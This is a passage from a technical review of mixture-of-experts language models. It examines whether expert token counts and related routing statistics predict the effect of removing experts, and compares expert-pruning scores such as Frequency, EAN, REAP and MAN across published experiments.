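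Removing parts of a model can raise its accuracy for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the neurons (small units inside each expert) that contributed most on medical multiple-choice questions. Qwen1.5-MoE's score on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", rose from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the removal stopped it from defaulting to "maybe". Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. An importance map based on these scores would make the removed neurons look harmful to medical knowledge.

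The choice of text also matters. The Spanish family of experts in Command A+ was clearly selective on passages from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts. On Wikipedia articles, removing the same experts also damaged Arabic enough to make the family's selectivity borderline.

Prompt format may be the most serious problem, because tasks usually differ in format as well as subject. Zhou and colleagues compared the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for written answers in the same subject or language, and only about 35% were the same. Two samples in the same format shared 67% of these neurons for multiple-choice questions and 61% for written answers.

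Removing neurons confirmed that the answer format can matter a great deal. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 84.4% on C-Eval's multiple-choice questions. Removing the top tenth of neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions cut the score to 37.4%, but removing the top tenth for Chinese written answers cut it only to 76.8%. In the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, either removal cut the score to below 30%, so the size of the format effect depends on the model. The multiple-choice format could also partly explain the differences between Cui and Yao's C-Eval and perplexity maps.

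The nine Mixtral tasks have the same weakness, because they differ in format as well as in the skill they test. Arithmetic required long strings of digits, and Dixit and colleagues gave partial credit for answers with only a few wrong digits. Language identification required only the name of a language, and the instructions were in the same language as the sentence. The capital-cities prompt was in English and included a worked example. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may matter for arithmetic because they calculate, but these layers could also matter because they help the model read and write long numbers. Ye and colleagues had the same problem with their older model, where the experts associated with classification were also associated with short answers.

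## How well do token counts predict the effect of removal, and why do they fail?

Expert 3 in layer 1 of Mixtral shows that the busiest expert in a layer is not always the most important, but one case is weak evidence about counts in general. Two papers from June 2026 compared many experts. Ding and colleagues removed experts one at a time and found only a weak relation between an expert's token count and the change in loss. Engmann and colleagues found no reliable sign that a busy expert matters more than a less busy one to a token that uses both. Counts can still be informative, because an expert that matters little to each token can matter a lot in total if it processes enough of them.

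### Removing experts one at a time

Ding and colleagues measured how much Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B's loss changed when they removed each expert. They plotted the changes in rank order for the 50 experts with the highest token counts and for the 50 with the highest gate weights. The change in loss did not shrink steadily along either ranking, as it would if the ranking were a good guide to importance. Removing some of the busiest experts hardly raised the loss, and removing others lowered it.

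They call the correlation weak but give no coefficient, and their choice of experts may make it look weaker than it is. Qwen1.5-MoE has 1,440 routed experts. If the 50 come from the whole model, they are its busiest 3.5% and differ much less in token count than the full set does. Assuming roughly normal distributions, a correlation of 0.7 across all 1,440 would shrink to about 0.3 among these 50. Token counts could then predict that removing a busy expert has more effect than removing an idle one, but fail to predict which busy experts matter most. If the 50 come from a single layer of 60, this objection mostly doesn't apply.

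Token counts are also less useful for comparing experts across a whole model, because they cannot reflect the greater importance of some layers. Every layer processes the same tokens and assigns each one to the same number of experts, so the average count per expert is the same in every layer. Yet when Engmann and colleagues zeroed a token's highest-weighted expert in OLMoE, the loss rose by an average of 0.009 nats in the first layer and 0.082 nats in the last.

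Some other measures also predict the effect of removal poorly. Within one layer, Ding and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the change in loss and the size of an expert's weights, activations or gradients.

The change in loss from removing an expert can be a worse guide for compression than gate weight. Ding and colleagues cut half of the channels (the small units inside each expert) from Qwen1.5-MoE and tried several rules for dividing the cuts among the experts in a layer. The intact model scored 61.5% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The trimmed model scored 57.3% when they divided the cuts by gate weight, 52.6% when they cut every expert equally, and 48.6% when they used the change in loss from removing each expert. They argue that removing a whole expert shows whether the model needs it, but not how many of its channels the model needs.

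### Comparing busy and quiet experts at the same token

Engmann and colleagues tested whether statistics collected in advance predict which expert a particular token needs. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and four statistics for each expert: its utilisation rate (its share of the tokens), the size of its activations, how much those activations vary, and its average gate weight when the router selects it. The test works as follows:

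1. Take a token from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and list the routed experts that process it in one layer.
2. Zero the expert with the highest value of the statistic and record how much the loss for the next token rises.
3. Restore that expert, zero the one with the lowest value, and record the rise again.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2.

They did this at 200 positions for each combination of statistic, layer and model. Four statistics, five layers per model and three models give 60 combinations, which they call cells. If busy experts matter more to each token, the average difference for utilisation rate should be positive.

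They report the result as Cohen's *d*, the average of the 200 differences divided by their standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 means that the higher-ranked expert matters more at about 58% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the values for utilisation rate.

| Model | Layers tested | Cohen's *d*, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
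| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0, 4, 7, 11, 15 | −0.071, −0.027, +0.029, +0.066, +0.051 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0, 6, 12, 18, 23 | −0.131, +0.012, +0.111, +0.009, −0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1, 7, 13, 20, 26 | −0.039, +0.044, +0.115, +0.163, +0.143 |

Even the largest of these, +0.163, corresponds to the busier expert mattering more at only about 56% of positions.

With 20 cells per model, one would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance on average. Engmann and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025. They also required a second test to agree, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and is less sensitive to a few extreme positions. None of the 60 cells passed both. The closest was the variation in activations at Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, where *d* was +0.222. Its *p*-value was 0.002 on the ordinary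 *t*-test but 0.036 on the Wilcoxon test. (The abstract that Engmann and colleagues gave the conference puts all effects below 0.17, but this cell exceeds that. The full paper gives the limit as 0.23.)

The researchers ran a control to check whether their test had found nothing because it was too weak. They ranked the same kind of expert pairs by gate weight at the token in question, instead of by an average over the whole text. In OLMoE's last layer, this ranking predicted which expert mattered more (*d* = +0.231, *p* = 0.0013). They conclude that 200 positions are enough to detect an effect, and that the statistics computed in advance failed because they average over many different tokens.

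### How much could 200 positions detect?

The control's Wilcoxon *p*-value was 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for its five layers. Engmann and colleagues rejected the Qwen1.5-MoE cell for failing this second test, and by the same rule the control would fail too, which makes it less reassuring. At the ordinary 5% level, both would pass.

The test was also too weak to detect small effects. With 200 positions, the 95% interval around each *d* extends about 0.14 either way, and a cell needs a *d* of roughly 0.22 to pass the corrected *t*-test. If the true effect were 0.15 everywhere, only about one cell in six would pass. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge the wide intervals and claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

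Small effects become easier to see when combined. The table averages the 15 cells for each statistic.

| Statistic used to rank the experts | Average *d* | Cells with a positive *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | +0.03 | 10 of 15 |
| Average gate weight | +0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Size of activations | +0.06 | 14 of 15 |
| Variation in activations | +0.06 | 12 of 15 |
| Gate weight at the token (control) | +0.08 | 13 of 15 |

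If the cells were independent, each average would have a standard error of about 0.02. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the cells share one collection of text and may share positions. Even so, the size of an expert's activations seems to have a small positive relation to its importance, since 14 positive values out of 15 would be very unlikely by chance. This contradicts Engmann and colleagues, who describe the signs as inconsistent within each statistic. It also puts the statistic close to the control, which was meant to show what a working predictor looks like.

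Utilisation rate is a worse predictor. Its average is less than two standard errors from zero, and most of that average comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A heavily used expert might matter slightly more to each token in that model, but the evidence for a general relation is very weak.

All three models are also highly redundant, so other experts can often make up for a missing one. The models use a smaller share of their routed experts for each token than Mixtral does, and Engmann and colleagues leave open whether token counts would predict the effect of removal better in Mixtral.

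### Importance per token and in total

The audit compares experts that are already processing the same token. It therefore tests whether busy experts matter more *per token*, while an importance map shows how much each expert matters *in total*. The two are related by

$$\Delta L_e = N_e\, \bar{\delta}_e + R_e$$

Here $\Delta L_e$ is the change in total loss over a text when expert *e* is disabled throughout. $N_e$ is the expert's token count, and $\bar{\delta}_e$ is the average rise in next-token loss from zeroing the expert at just one of its tokens. $R_e$ covers everything else, mainly effects on later tokens.

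Suppose one expert processes 600 tokens and removing it raises the loss by an average of 0.0005 nats per token, while another processes 400 tokens with an average increase of 0.01. Ignoring any effect on later tokens, removing the first raises the total loss by 0.3 nats and removing the second raises it by 4. Token counts rank the two experts in the wrong order because the second has 20 times the effect per token.

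If both experts instead have an average effect of 0.002 nats per token, their total effects are 1.2 and 0.8 nats, and the counts rank them correctly. Yet Engmann and colleagues' test would show no difference between them, because their average effects per token are equal. So *d* can be zero even when counts perfectly predict total importance. The audit undermines the idea that experts with higher counts matter more at each token, but it does not measure how well counts predict the effect of disabling an expert throughout a text.

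It also leaves out $R_e$, which is probably the largest term for an expert that creates an attention sink.

Zhou and colleagues show how much of a measured pattern can come from counts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contributions to a layer's output. The score is the square root of the sum of squared contributions, so it grows with both the number of tokens and the size of each contribution. To separate the two, they divided it by the square root of the expert's token count:

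$$\bar{I} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{N_e}}$$

For example, a neuron that contributes 2 units to each of 100 tokens and one that contributes 1 unit to each of 400 tokens both have a score of 20. After the division, their scores are 2 and 1.

They then located the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a tenth of the experts held 67% of these neurons by the original score and 41% after dividing by token counts. An even spread would give about 10%. Much of the concentration came from how often the router used those experts, but much of it remained after the division. In Qwen1.5-MoE the share fell only from 42% to 36%. These scores show that experts differ per token, but not how much the differences matter, because they measure the size of contributions rather than their effect on the loss.

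Multiplying by the count can also make a useful score worse. Liu and colleagues compared the average length of an expert's output vector per token with the total length over all its tokens, which is the average multiplied by the token count. They scored the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B on general web text and deleted the lowest-scoring quarter in each layer. The intact model scored 87.1% on the programming test EvalPlus, compared with 86.8% after deletion by average length and 0.1% after deletion by total length.

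The text used for scoring explains most of this gap. Experts that matter for code may process few tokens of ordinary web text, so their totals on that text are small even if their outputs are large. When Liu and colleagues scored the experts on code instead, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 87.1% and 86.4%.

*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) gives a related bound. If an expert receives a share $p_e$ of the tokens, and the average error over the whole text is $L$, the average error on that expert's own tokens can be as large as $L/p_e$. For an expert that receives 1% of the tokens, an overall error of 0.02 can therefore mean an error as high as 2 on those tokens. A total or an overall average can hide severe damage to a rarely used expert's work, which becomes visible when the text needs that expert.

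Low counts still give some indication of total importance. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports that removing the 727 least-used experts from Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, lowered no test score by more than 5 points. Neither did removing them together with a separate set that worked only on images, for a total of 24% of the model's experts. Removing 1,454 random experts, apparently the same number as in the combined set, lowered scores by 11.6 points on the visual test V\* and 7.5 on ZoomBench. It can therefore be sensible to avoid removing experts with high counts, even if the count is a poor guide to an expert's exact importance.

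### Training pushes counts towards the average

Developers train most of these models to use their experts evenly, which removes much of the variation that a useful predictor would need.

The scheme that adjusts a bias on each expert's score, instead of adding a balancing loss, acts directly on the counts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the rule:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\, \operatorname{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

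Here $b_i$ is the bias that the router adds to expert *i*'s score when choosing experts, $n_i$ is the expert's token count in the latest batch, $\bar{n}$ is the average count, and *u* is a small step. If the average is 512 tokens, the rule lowers the bias of an expert with 700 tokens by *u* and raises the bias of one with 400 by *u*. It lowers a busy expert's bias even if that expert is more useful than the others.

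*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) extends this observation to the balancing losses of current open models. These losses and their gradients depend on router scores and overall routing statistics, not on what the experts output or whether a different choice of experts would have predicted the next token better. Balancing therefore does not make an expert's token count reflect its usefulness.

The effect of this flattening on prediction can be estimated. Suppose that later tokens do not matter, all experts help, and an expert's count is unrelated to its effect per token. If $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the counts, and $\sigma_\delta$ that of the effects per token, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and that of the total effect is

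$$\frac{\sigma_N}{\sqrt{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}}$$

In Mixtral, half of the experts process between about 24% and 27% of the tokens, which corresponds to a $\sigma_N$ of about 0.09 if we ignore the outliers. If effects per token typically vary by a factor of two around their average, $\sigma_\delta$ is about 0.69 and the correlation is only 0.13. If counts varied as much as effects per token, the correlation would be 0.71.

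This makes balancing a plausible cause, but the evidence that it is the main one is indirect. Engmann and colleagues' models add little evidence, because utilisation rate failed in both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, even though OLMoE's developers weighted the balancing loss ten times as heavily. A proper test would be to train the same model several times with different balancing strengths, then compare how well the counts predict importance in each version.

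### Some selections carry little weight

Counts ignore gate weights, which can differ widely among the experts that process a token. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) averaged the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B by rank. The scores fell steeply over roughly the first half of the eight selected experts and then levelled off. The gap between the first and fifth ranks was over 3.9%, while an equal split among all 128 experts would give each 0.8%. Experts in the flat part had similar scores, so small changes in a token's vector could presumably change which of them the router selects.

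Models differ in how evenly they weight the selected experts. *What Gets Activated* (2026) describes routing as typically concentrated on the top one or two experts, but *Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks* (2025) found nearly equal gate weights among the eight experts selected in the model it studied. In such a model, unequal gate weights cannot be the main reason token counts fail to predict the effect of removal.

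Even balanced counts can hide unequal gate weights. Li, Jin and colleagues, in an online post about training models with 512 experts per layer, compare two versions of a measure of imbalance:

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\text{largest load} - \text{average load}}{\text{average load}}$$

The usual version defines an expert's load as its token count, while theirs uses the sum of its gate weights. Suppose four experts each process 100 tokens, but their gate weights add up to 80, 50, 40 and 30. The usual measure is zero, suggesting perfect balance, but theirs is (80 − 50)/50, or 0.6.

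Adding gate weights to the count does not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues found that gate weights were also poorly related to the change in loss, and average gate weight was the weakest of the four statistics in Engmann and colleagues' audit. In the control, the gate weight at the token itself had only a modest effect, even between the most and least heavily weighted experts.

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, looked for experts with low gate weights and high importance. They took tokens that the model had predicted poorly and measured the average rise in loss when they removed an expert from those it was processing. They redistributed the removed expert's gate weight to the others in proportion to their own. Because the measure is an average per token, processing more tokens does not in itself raise an expert's score. In layer 22 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they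 found many experts with high importance by this measure and very low gate probabilities.

They then added this importance score to the router's own scores, so that the model would select the more important experts more often. This raised the average score on a group of factuality tests from 48.0% to 49.3% without further training. The gain is small, but it suggests that the router had been scoring some useful experts too low.

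The scores of individual experts are less certain because they rest on few tokens. Hu and colleagues describe a calibration sample of about 1,000 tokens. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process only about 63 of them, and only the hard ones count towards its score. One or two badly affected predictions could therefore make an ordinary expert look vital.

### A large output can have little effect

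Engmann and colleagues also traced what happens between the router and the prediction. For each tested layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, they calculated two correlations across the 60 routed experts. The first is between an expert's gate weight and its displacement, which is how far zeroing the expert moves the residual stream. The second is between displacement and "relative compensation", their measure of an expert's effect on the model's output scores.

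| Layer | Gate weight and displacement | Displacement and effect on output scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 23 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Gate weight and displacement are correlated partly because zeroing an expert removes its output multiplied by its gate weight. If all output vectors were equally long, the correlation would be almost perfect. It is weaker because some experts produce much longer vectors than others.

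Most of the information is lost between displacement and the prediction. If gate weight affected the output scores only through the size of the displacement, its correlation with those scores would be roughly the product in the last column, at most 0.25. Token counts are an even less direct measure because they also omit the gate weight.

OLMoE shows a similar pattern, except that displacement is a good guide only in the last layer. This fits the control, where the gate weight at the token predicted importance most clearly in that layer. One possible reason is that no later layer can weaken or redirect the change. But the control gave no clear result in the last layers of the other two models (*d* = +0.112 in Qwen1.5-MoE and +0.098 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite). Engmann and colleagues treat the effect as specific to OLMoE. The data hardly support this, because the standard error of a difference between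 two models is about 0.10, nearly as large as the gap between OLMoE's +0.231 and Qwen1.5-MoE's +0.112.

The size of the displacement does not by itself explain the result in OLMoE's last layer. Displacement grew by a similar factor between the first and last layers of both models, about 41-fold in OLMoE and about 38-fold in Qwen1.5-MoE, but in Qwen1.5-MoE its relation to output scores did not strengthen in the last layer.

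The size of an expert's output does not show its direction. *TENP* (2026) points out that an expert could copy its input and still have a large output with a high gate weight. Such an output does not change the direction of the residual stream, so normalisation removes its effect on the next block. *TENP* therefore multiplies together each expert's gate weight, its output length, and one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output. The last factor is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

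This correction detects experts that copy their input, but an output can change the direction of the residual stream and still be useless. Later layers may not respond to the change, or it may affect only words that were already very unlikely to come next. Detecting this requires running the rest of the model or using its gradients.

### Other experts can do the same work

An expert's count shows how often the router chose it but not how easily other experts could replace it.

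Li and colleagues describe how token counts could fail to predict the effect of removal even in a model with balanced counts. They measure the gap between a token's highest router score and the lowest score among its eight selected experts. If the gap is small, the router barely distinguishes between the selected experts, and probably barely distinguishes them from those that narrowly missed selection. Several experts may then learn to respond to similar tokens, so that each has a normal count but none is essential. In their 512-expert models, small gaps were more common in early layers, where the tokens' vectors may not yet differ enough for the router to separate them.

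Experts that work only on images can be used heavily without mattering much. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 123 such experts by the definition in *Lit Up but Not Needed*. Removing them lowered the average score on five tests by 1.0 point, the same as removing 123 random experts. Removing experts that were used heavily for images but also used for text lowered the average by 13.5 points, although that set may have been a different size. An expert's share of image tokens therefore did not show whether the model needed it to understand images.

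Athmaram and colleagues also suggest that the remaining experts may have compensated, which would be one reason why removing one topic-linked expert had no reliable effect in their experiment. They propose removing a whole path instead, which is the sequence of experts a token visits from layer to layer. If the remaining experts were compensating, removing a path should do much more damage than removing one expert.

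Replacement by a new expert cannot explain Engmann and colleagues' result, because they zeroed experts, which does not make the router choose substitutes. The token's other selected experts could still have supplied much of the same information. Replacement may also matter less than expected when experts are masked, since Liu and colleagues selected nearly the same experts for deletion with and without the rerouting term. But they did not test whether replacements preserved the model's predictions.

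### Some experts make predictions worse

An expert's effect can be negative, which a token count can't show because it is never below zero. If an expert makes predictions worse, a higher count can mean more harm. Ding and colleagues found that the loss went down when they removed some of the busy experts. Hu and colleagues also found experts that were harmful on hard tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Routers can make such mistakes because of how they are trained. During training, the model normally runs only the experts that the router selects. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* explains that the router therefore gets no direct comparison with another set of experts that needs the same amount of computation. The router may keep selecting an expert that was useful on average in training, even on tokens where another would do better.

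Noise can produce the same appearance, and may have done so in Cui and Yao's C-Eval map and Dixit and colleagues' test on GSM8K. If an expert has almost no effect, its measured effect will be below zero about half the time.

Hu and colleagues' choice of hard tokens biases their results. The intact model gave these tokens a low probability, so a random change has more room to improve the prediction than to worsen it. Removing an expert could improve predictions on these tokens but harm them on the rest of the text, and their measure would record only the improvement.

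Researchers could check for both problems by retesting the model without the apparently harmful experts on a fresh sample that includes easy and hard tokens. If removing the experts no longer helps, the original result was probably noise, or the experts are harmful only on the kind of text used in the first test.

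## Why can experts be pruned by token count without much harm?

Token counts poorly indicate how much an expert matters to a particular token, yet deleting the least-used experts can leave a model almost as good as before. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on programming examples, counted how often the router chose each expert, and deleted the least-used quarter in every layer. The average score on two programming tests fell from 55.8% to 55.3%. When they used mathematics examples for the counts instead, the pruned model averaged 88.8% on two mathematics tests, compared with 88.7% for the intact model.

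In one-shot expert pruning, the developer runs the intact model over a calibration set, scores each expert, and deletes the lowest-scoring experts along with their entries in the router. The model gets no further training. Deleting experts this way has the same effect as masking many experts at once.

Counts can succeed at this partly because models have experts to spare, and partly because a count does contain information about the calibration text.

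### Redundancy within a layer

Engmann and colleagues tested how many of a token's eight experts OLMoE can lose. At one token in one layer, they zeroed the expert with the highest gate weight, then the top two, and so on until only one was left. They did this at 500 positions in each of six layers. The table gives the average rise in loss for the next token, in nats.

| Layer | 1 expert zeroed | 2 zeroed | 4 zeroed | 7 zeroed |
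|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight experts raises the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.09. In layer 15, the last layer, it raises the loss by 0.431 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

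Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning by routing statistics works because almost any choice of experts can be removed from the early layers with little harm, not because the statistics identify the dispensable ones. If they are right, pruning experts at random from those layers would also look successful. A rule's success is therefore evidence that it chose well only if random pruning does more harm.

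The effect of disabling experts also varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. With seven experts off in layer 15, the median rise in loss is below 0.02 nats, but the 95th percentile is 2.633. For one token in twenty, the probability of the correct next token falls to a fourteenth of its original value or less. Even in layer 9, the 95th percentile is 0.709 nats, which roughly halves the probability. Disabling these experts barely affects most tokens but severely affects a few, and a count gives every token the same weight. In *Less Token, More Signal*, Zong, Zhang and colleagues criticize existing pruning methods for this equal weighting and instead score experts on a selection of informative tokens. They deleted half of the experts in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and report minimal loss of performance.

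A model's redundancy also depends on the task. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that when models that read images used only two experts per token, they scored at or near zero on three tests that require transcribing text from an image. Their scores on multiple-choice tests fell much less.

Redundancy within a layer can't be the whole explanation, because pruning removes experts from every layer and for every token. Liu and colleagues deleted the least-used quarter of OLMoE's experts throughout the model. The score on GSM8K fell from 68.2% to 3.3% when they counted tokens on web text, but only to 59.3% when they counted them on mathematics text. Both tests used the same model, the same rule and the same number of deleted experts, so the choice of experts mattered a great deal.

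Random deletion gives a similar result for Mixtral, which is less redundant than the models that Engmann and colleagues studied. In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted a quarter of Mixtral's experts. Perplexity on web text rose from 7.44 to 12.74 when they chose the experts at random, but only to 8.56 when they chose those with the smallest total output.

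Part of the harm from random deletion may come from losing a single expert. Two of Jaiswal and colleagues' random runs each deleted one expert per layer, yielding perplexities of 11.25 and 7.94. Each run had a 1 in 8 chance of deleting the super expert, expert 3 in layer 1. If only the worse run deleted it, that could account for much of the gap.

### What a count records about the text

The least-used experts matter little *on the text where they were least used*. Two experiments on versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B make this very clear. In both, the researchers deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in each layer:

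- Liu and colleagues counted on web text. The pruned model's average on eight multiple-choice tests was 73.2%, almost the same as the intact model's 73.7%. Its score on the programming test EvalPlus fell from 87.1% to zero.
- Lasby and colleagues counted on programming text. The score on EvalPlus fell only from 81.4% to 80.5%, but the average on multiple-choice tests fell from 72.1% to 60.0%.

When Liu and colleagues counted on programming text, their model also kept nearly all of its programming ability, scoring 86.2% on EvalPlus.

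When the text used for counting matches the task, pruning by token count helps because it disturbs as few of the router's choices as possible. Suppose each token uses eight experts in a layer, and the least-used quarter of the layer's experts receives 4% of the router's assignments. Deleting that quarter removes an average of 0.32 of the eight experts each token uses, while deleting a random quarter would remove an average of two. Even a redundant model benefits from this smaller disruption, but the method doesn't account for which choices matter most.

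Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, found that how often an expert was used did not depend strongly on the calibration set. They worked with Mixtral, whose router routes text on different subjects in much the same way. The models in Liu and colleagues' study have more and smaller experts, which probably explains the disagreement.

### A family of scores

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to counting. Liu and colleagues fit several of them into one formula:

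$$S_j(b, \alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{x \,\to\, j} g_j(x)^{\alpha}\, \lVert E_j(x) \rVert^{\beta}$$

The sum runs over the tokens *x* that the router sends to expert *j*, and $N_j$ is the number of those tokens. Setting *b* to 0 keeps the sum, so an expert's score rises as it processes more tokens, while setting *b* to 1 turns the sum into an average per token. The exponents α and β control how much the gate weight and the length of the expert's output vector affect the score, and setting either exponent to 0 removes its factor.

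The table compares two invented experts. Expert P processes 600 tokens, each with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2. Expert Q processes 100 tokens, each with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output of length 10.

| Score | *b*, α, β | Meaning | P | Q | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0, 0, 0 | token count | 600 | 100 | Q |
| SEER | 0, 1, 0 | total gate weight | 60 | 50 | Q |
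| EAN (expert activation norm) | 0, 0, 1 | total output length | 1,200 | 1,000 | Q |
| Gate-weighted EAN | 0, 1, 1 | total of gate weight × output length | 120 | 500 | P |
| REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) | 1, 1, 1 | average of gate weight × output length | 0.2 | 5 | P |
| MAN (mean activation norm) | 1, 0, 1 | average output length | 2 | 10 | P |

Whenever the router selects Q, it adds 25 times as much to the layer's output as P does, but Frequency, SEER and EAN would all delete Q first because it processes fewer tokens.

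Jaiswal and colleagues compared many criteria on Mixtral and found that EAN did best overall, ahead of token counts. Lasby and colleagues proposed REAP. Liu and colleagues derived MAN from the formula, along with MSAN, which squares the output lengths before averaging.

The score used by MoNE, which replaces experts with constant vectors, does not fit the formula. It combines how much the router uses an expert with how much the expert's output varies, which suits a method that keeps the average output.

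### Pruning for general use

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on four models and 16 tests of programming, writing, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The models were OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which has 64 routed experts per layer. To imitate a developer who doesn't know how people will use the model, they scored the experts on general web text. The table shows the overall average, in percent, after they deleted a quarter of the experts.

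| Model | Intact | Frequency | EAN | REAP | MAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 39.6 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 44.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 65.4 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.4 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 61.9 | 70.7 |

MAN did best in three of the models, and MSAN did best in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 23.7%. But only Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed close to its original score. The two smaller models lost about half their original scores or more under every rule, so general-purpose pruning did them substantial harm.

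Liu and colleagues average the tests in a way that puts token counts at a disadvantage. Programming and mathematics make up four of the six components, while the eight multiple-choice tests make up only one. Pruning Qwen3-30B-A3B by Frequency gave slightly better multiple-choice results than pruning by MAN (73.2% against 72.7%) and better writing (63.2% against 57.0%). If each multiple-choice test counted separately, MAN's lead would shrink from about 30 points to about 13. That is still large, but the lead comes from skills that are rare in the web text used to score the experts.

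No score was best in every case. A separate comparison tested Frequency, SEER, EAN, REAP and MoNE on OLMoE and ERNIE with three kinds of calibration text, and each of the five scores came first on at least one test.

Liu and colleagues tested which part of an expert's score makes the ranking depend on the text. They scored experts on web, programming and mathematics text, then compared the three lists of experts to delete. Dividing by the token count made the lists much more alike, and ignoring gate weights also helped. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using average output length, without gate weights, for general-purpose pruning.

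### Pruning for one task

The dependence of token counts on the text can be useful when a developer wants a model for one purpose. Liu and colleagues scored the experts on programming text before testing programming, and on mathematics text before testing mathematics. Pruning by frequency then worked far better. OLMoE, for instance, kept its EvalPlus score of 34.1% after losing a quarter of its experts.

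Liu and colleagues conclude that task-specific pruning benefits from keeping token counts and gate weights in the score. Their results support this only weakly. They tested nine scores in six combinations of model and pruning level. The score with the best average rank was a sum over tokens in four combinations and a per-token average in the other two. Since five of the nine scores were sums, this could easily happen by chance.

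The token count alone never ranked first, and it ranked last in three of the six combinations. Even in this setting, the evidence favours combining the count with output length over using the count alone.

### Where counts fall behind

Lasby and colleagues' programming results show that the gap between token counts and other scores can grow quickly. Their calibration text included programming. The table gives average scores in percent.

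| Model | Experts deleted | Intact | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | 58.0 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
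| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

Removing a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts gives nearly the same result whichever of the three scores is used to choose them. Engmann and colleagues describe this situation, where a good outcome can't be used to judge the pruning rule. The results differ when half of the experts are removed or the model is larger. In Qwen3-Coder-480B, pruning half of the experts by token count destroys the ability to write code, while pruning half by REAP lowers performance by less than two points.

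The argument for REAP starts from what happens to a token when its expert *j* is gone. Expert *r* takes its place, with a gate weight $g_r'$ that is no larger than the one *j* had. Leaving aside the changed weights of the other experts, the error for that token is at most

$$\lVert g_j E_j - g_r' E_r \rVert \;\le\; g_j \left( \lVert E_j \rVert + \lVert E_r \rVert \right)$$

Deleting experts with a small $g_j \lVert E_j \rVert$ keeps this limit low. Lasby and colleagues average this product only over the tokens routed to the expert, so that pruning keeps a specialist that receives few tokens but has a strong effect.

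The limit is a worst case, so the real error can be much smaller. In the earlier worked example, where expert C replaces expert A, the limit is 2.38, but their contributions differ by only 0.54 because A and C produce similar vectors. REAP therefore protects A even though C could replace it. REAP improves on the token count by including the strength of an expert's output, but like the count, it ignores whether another expert could produce a similar output.

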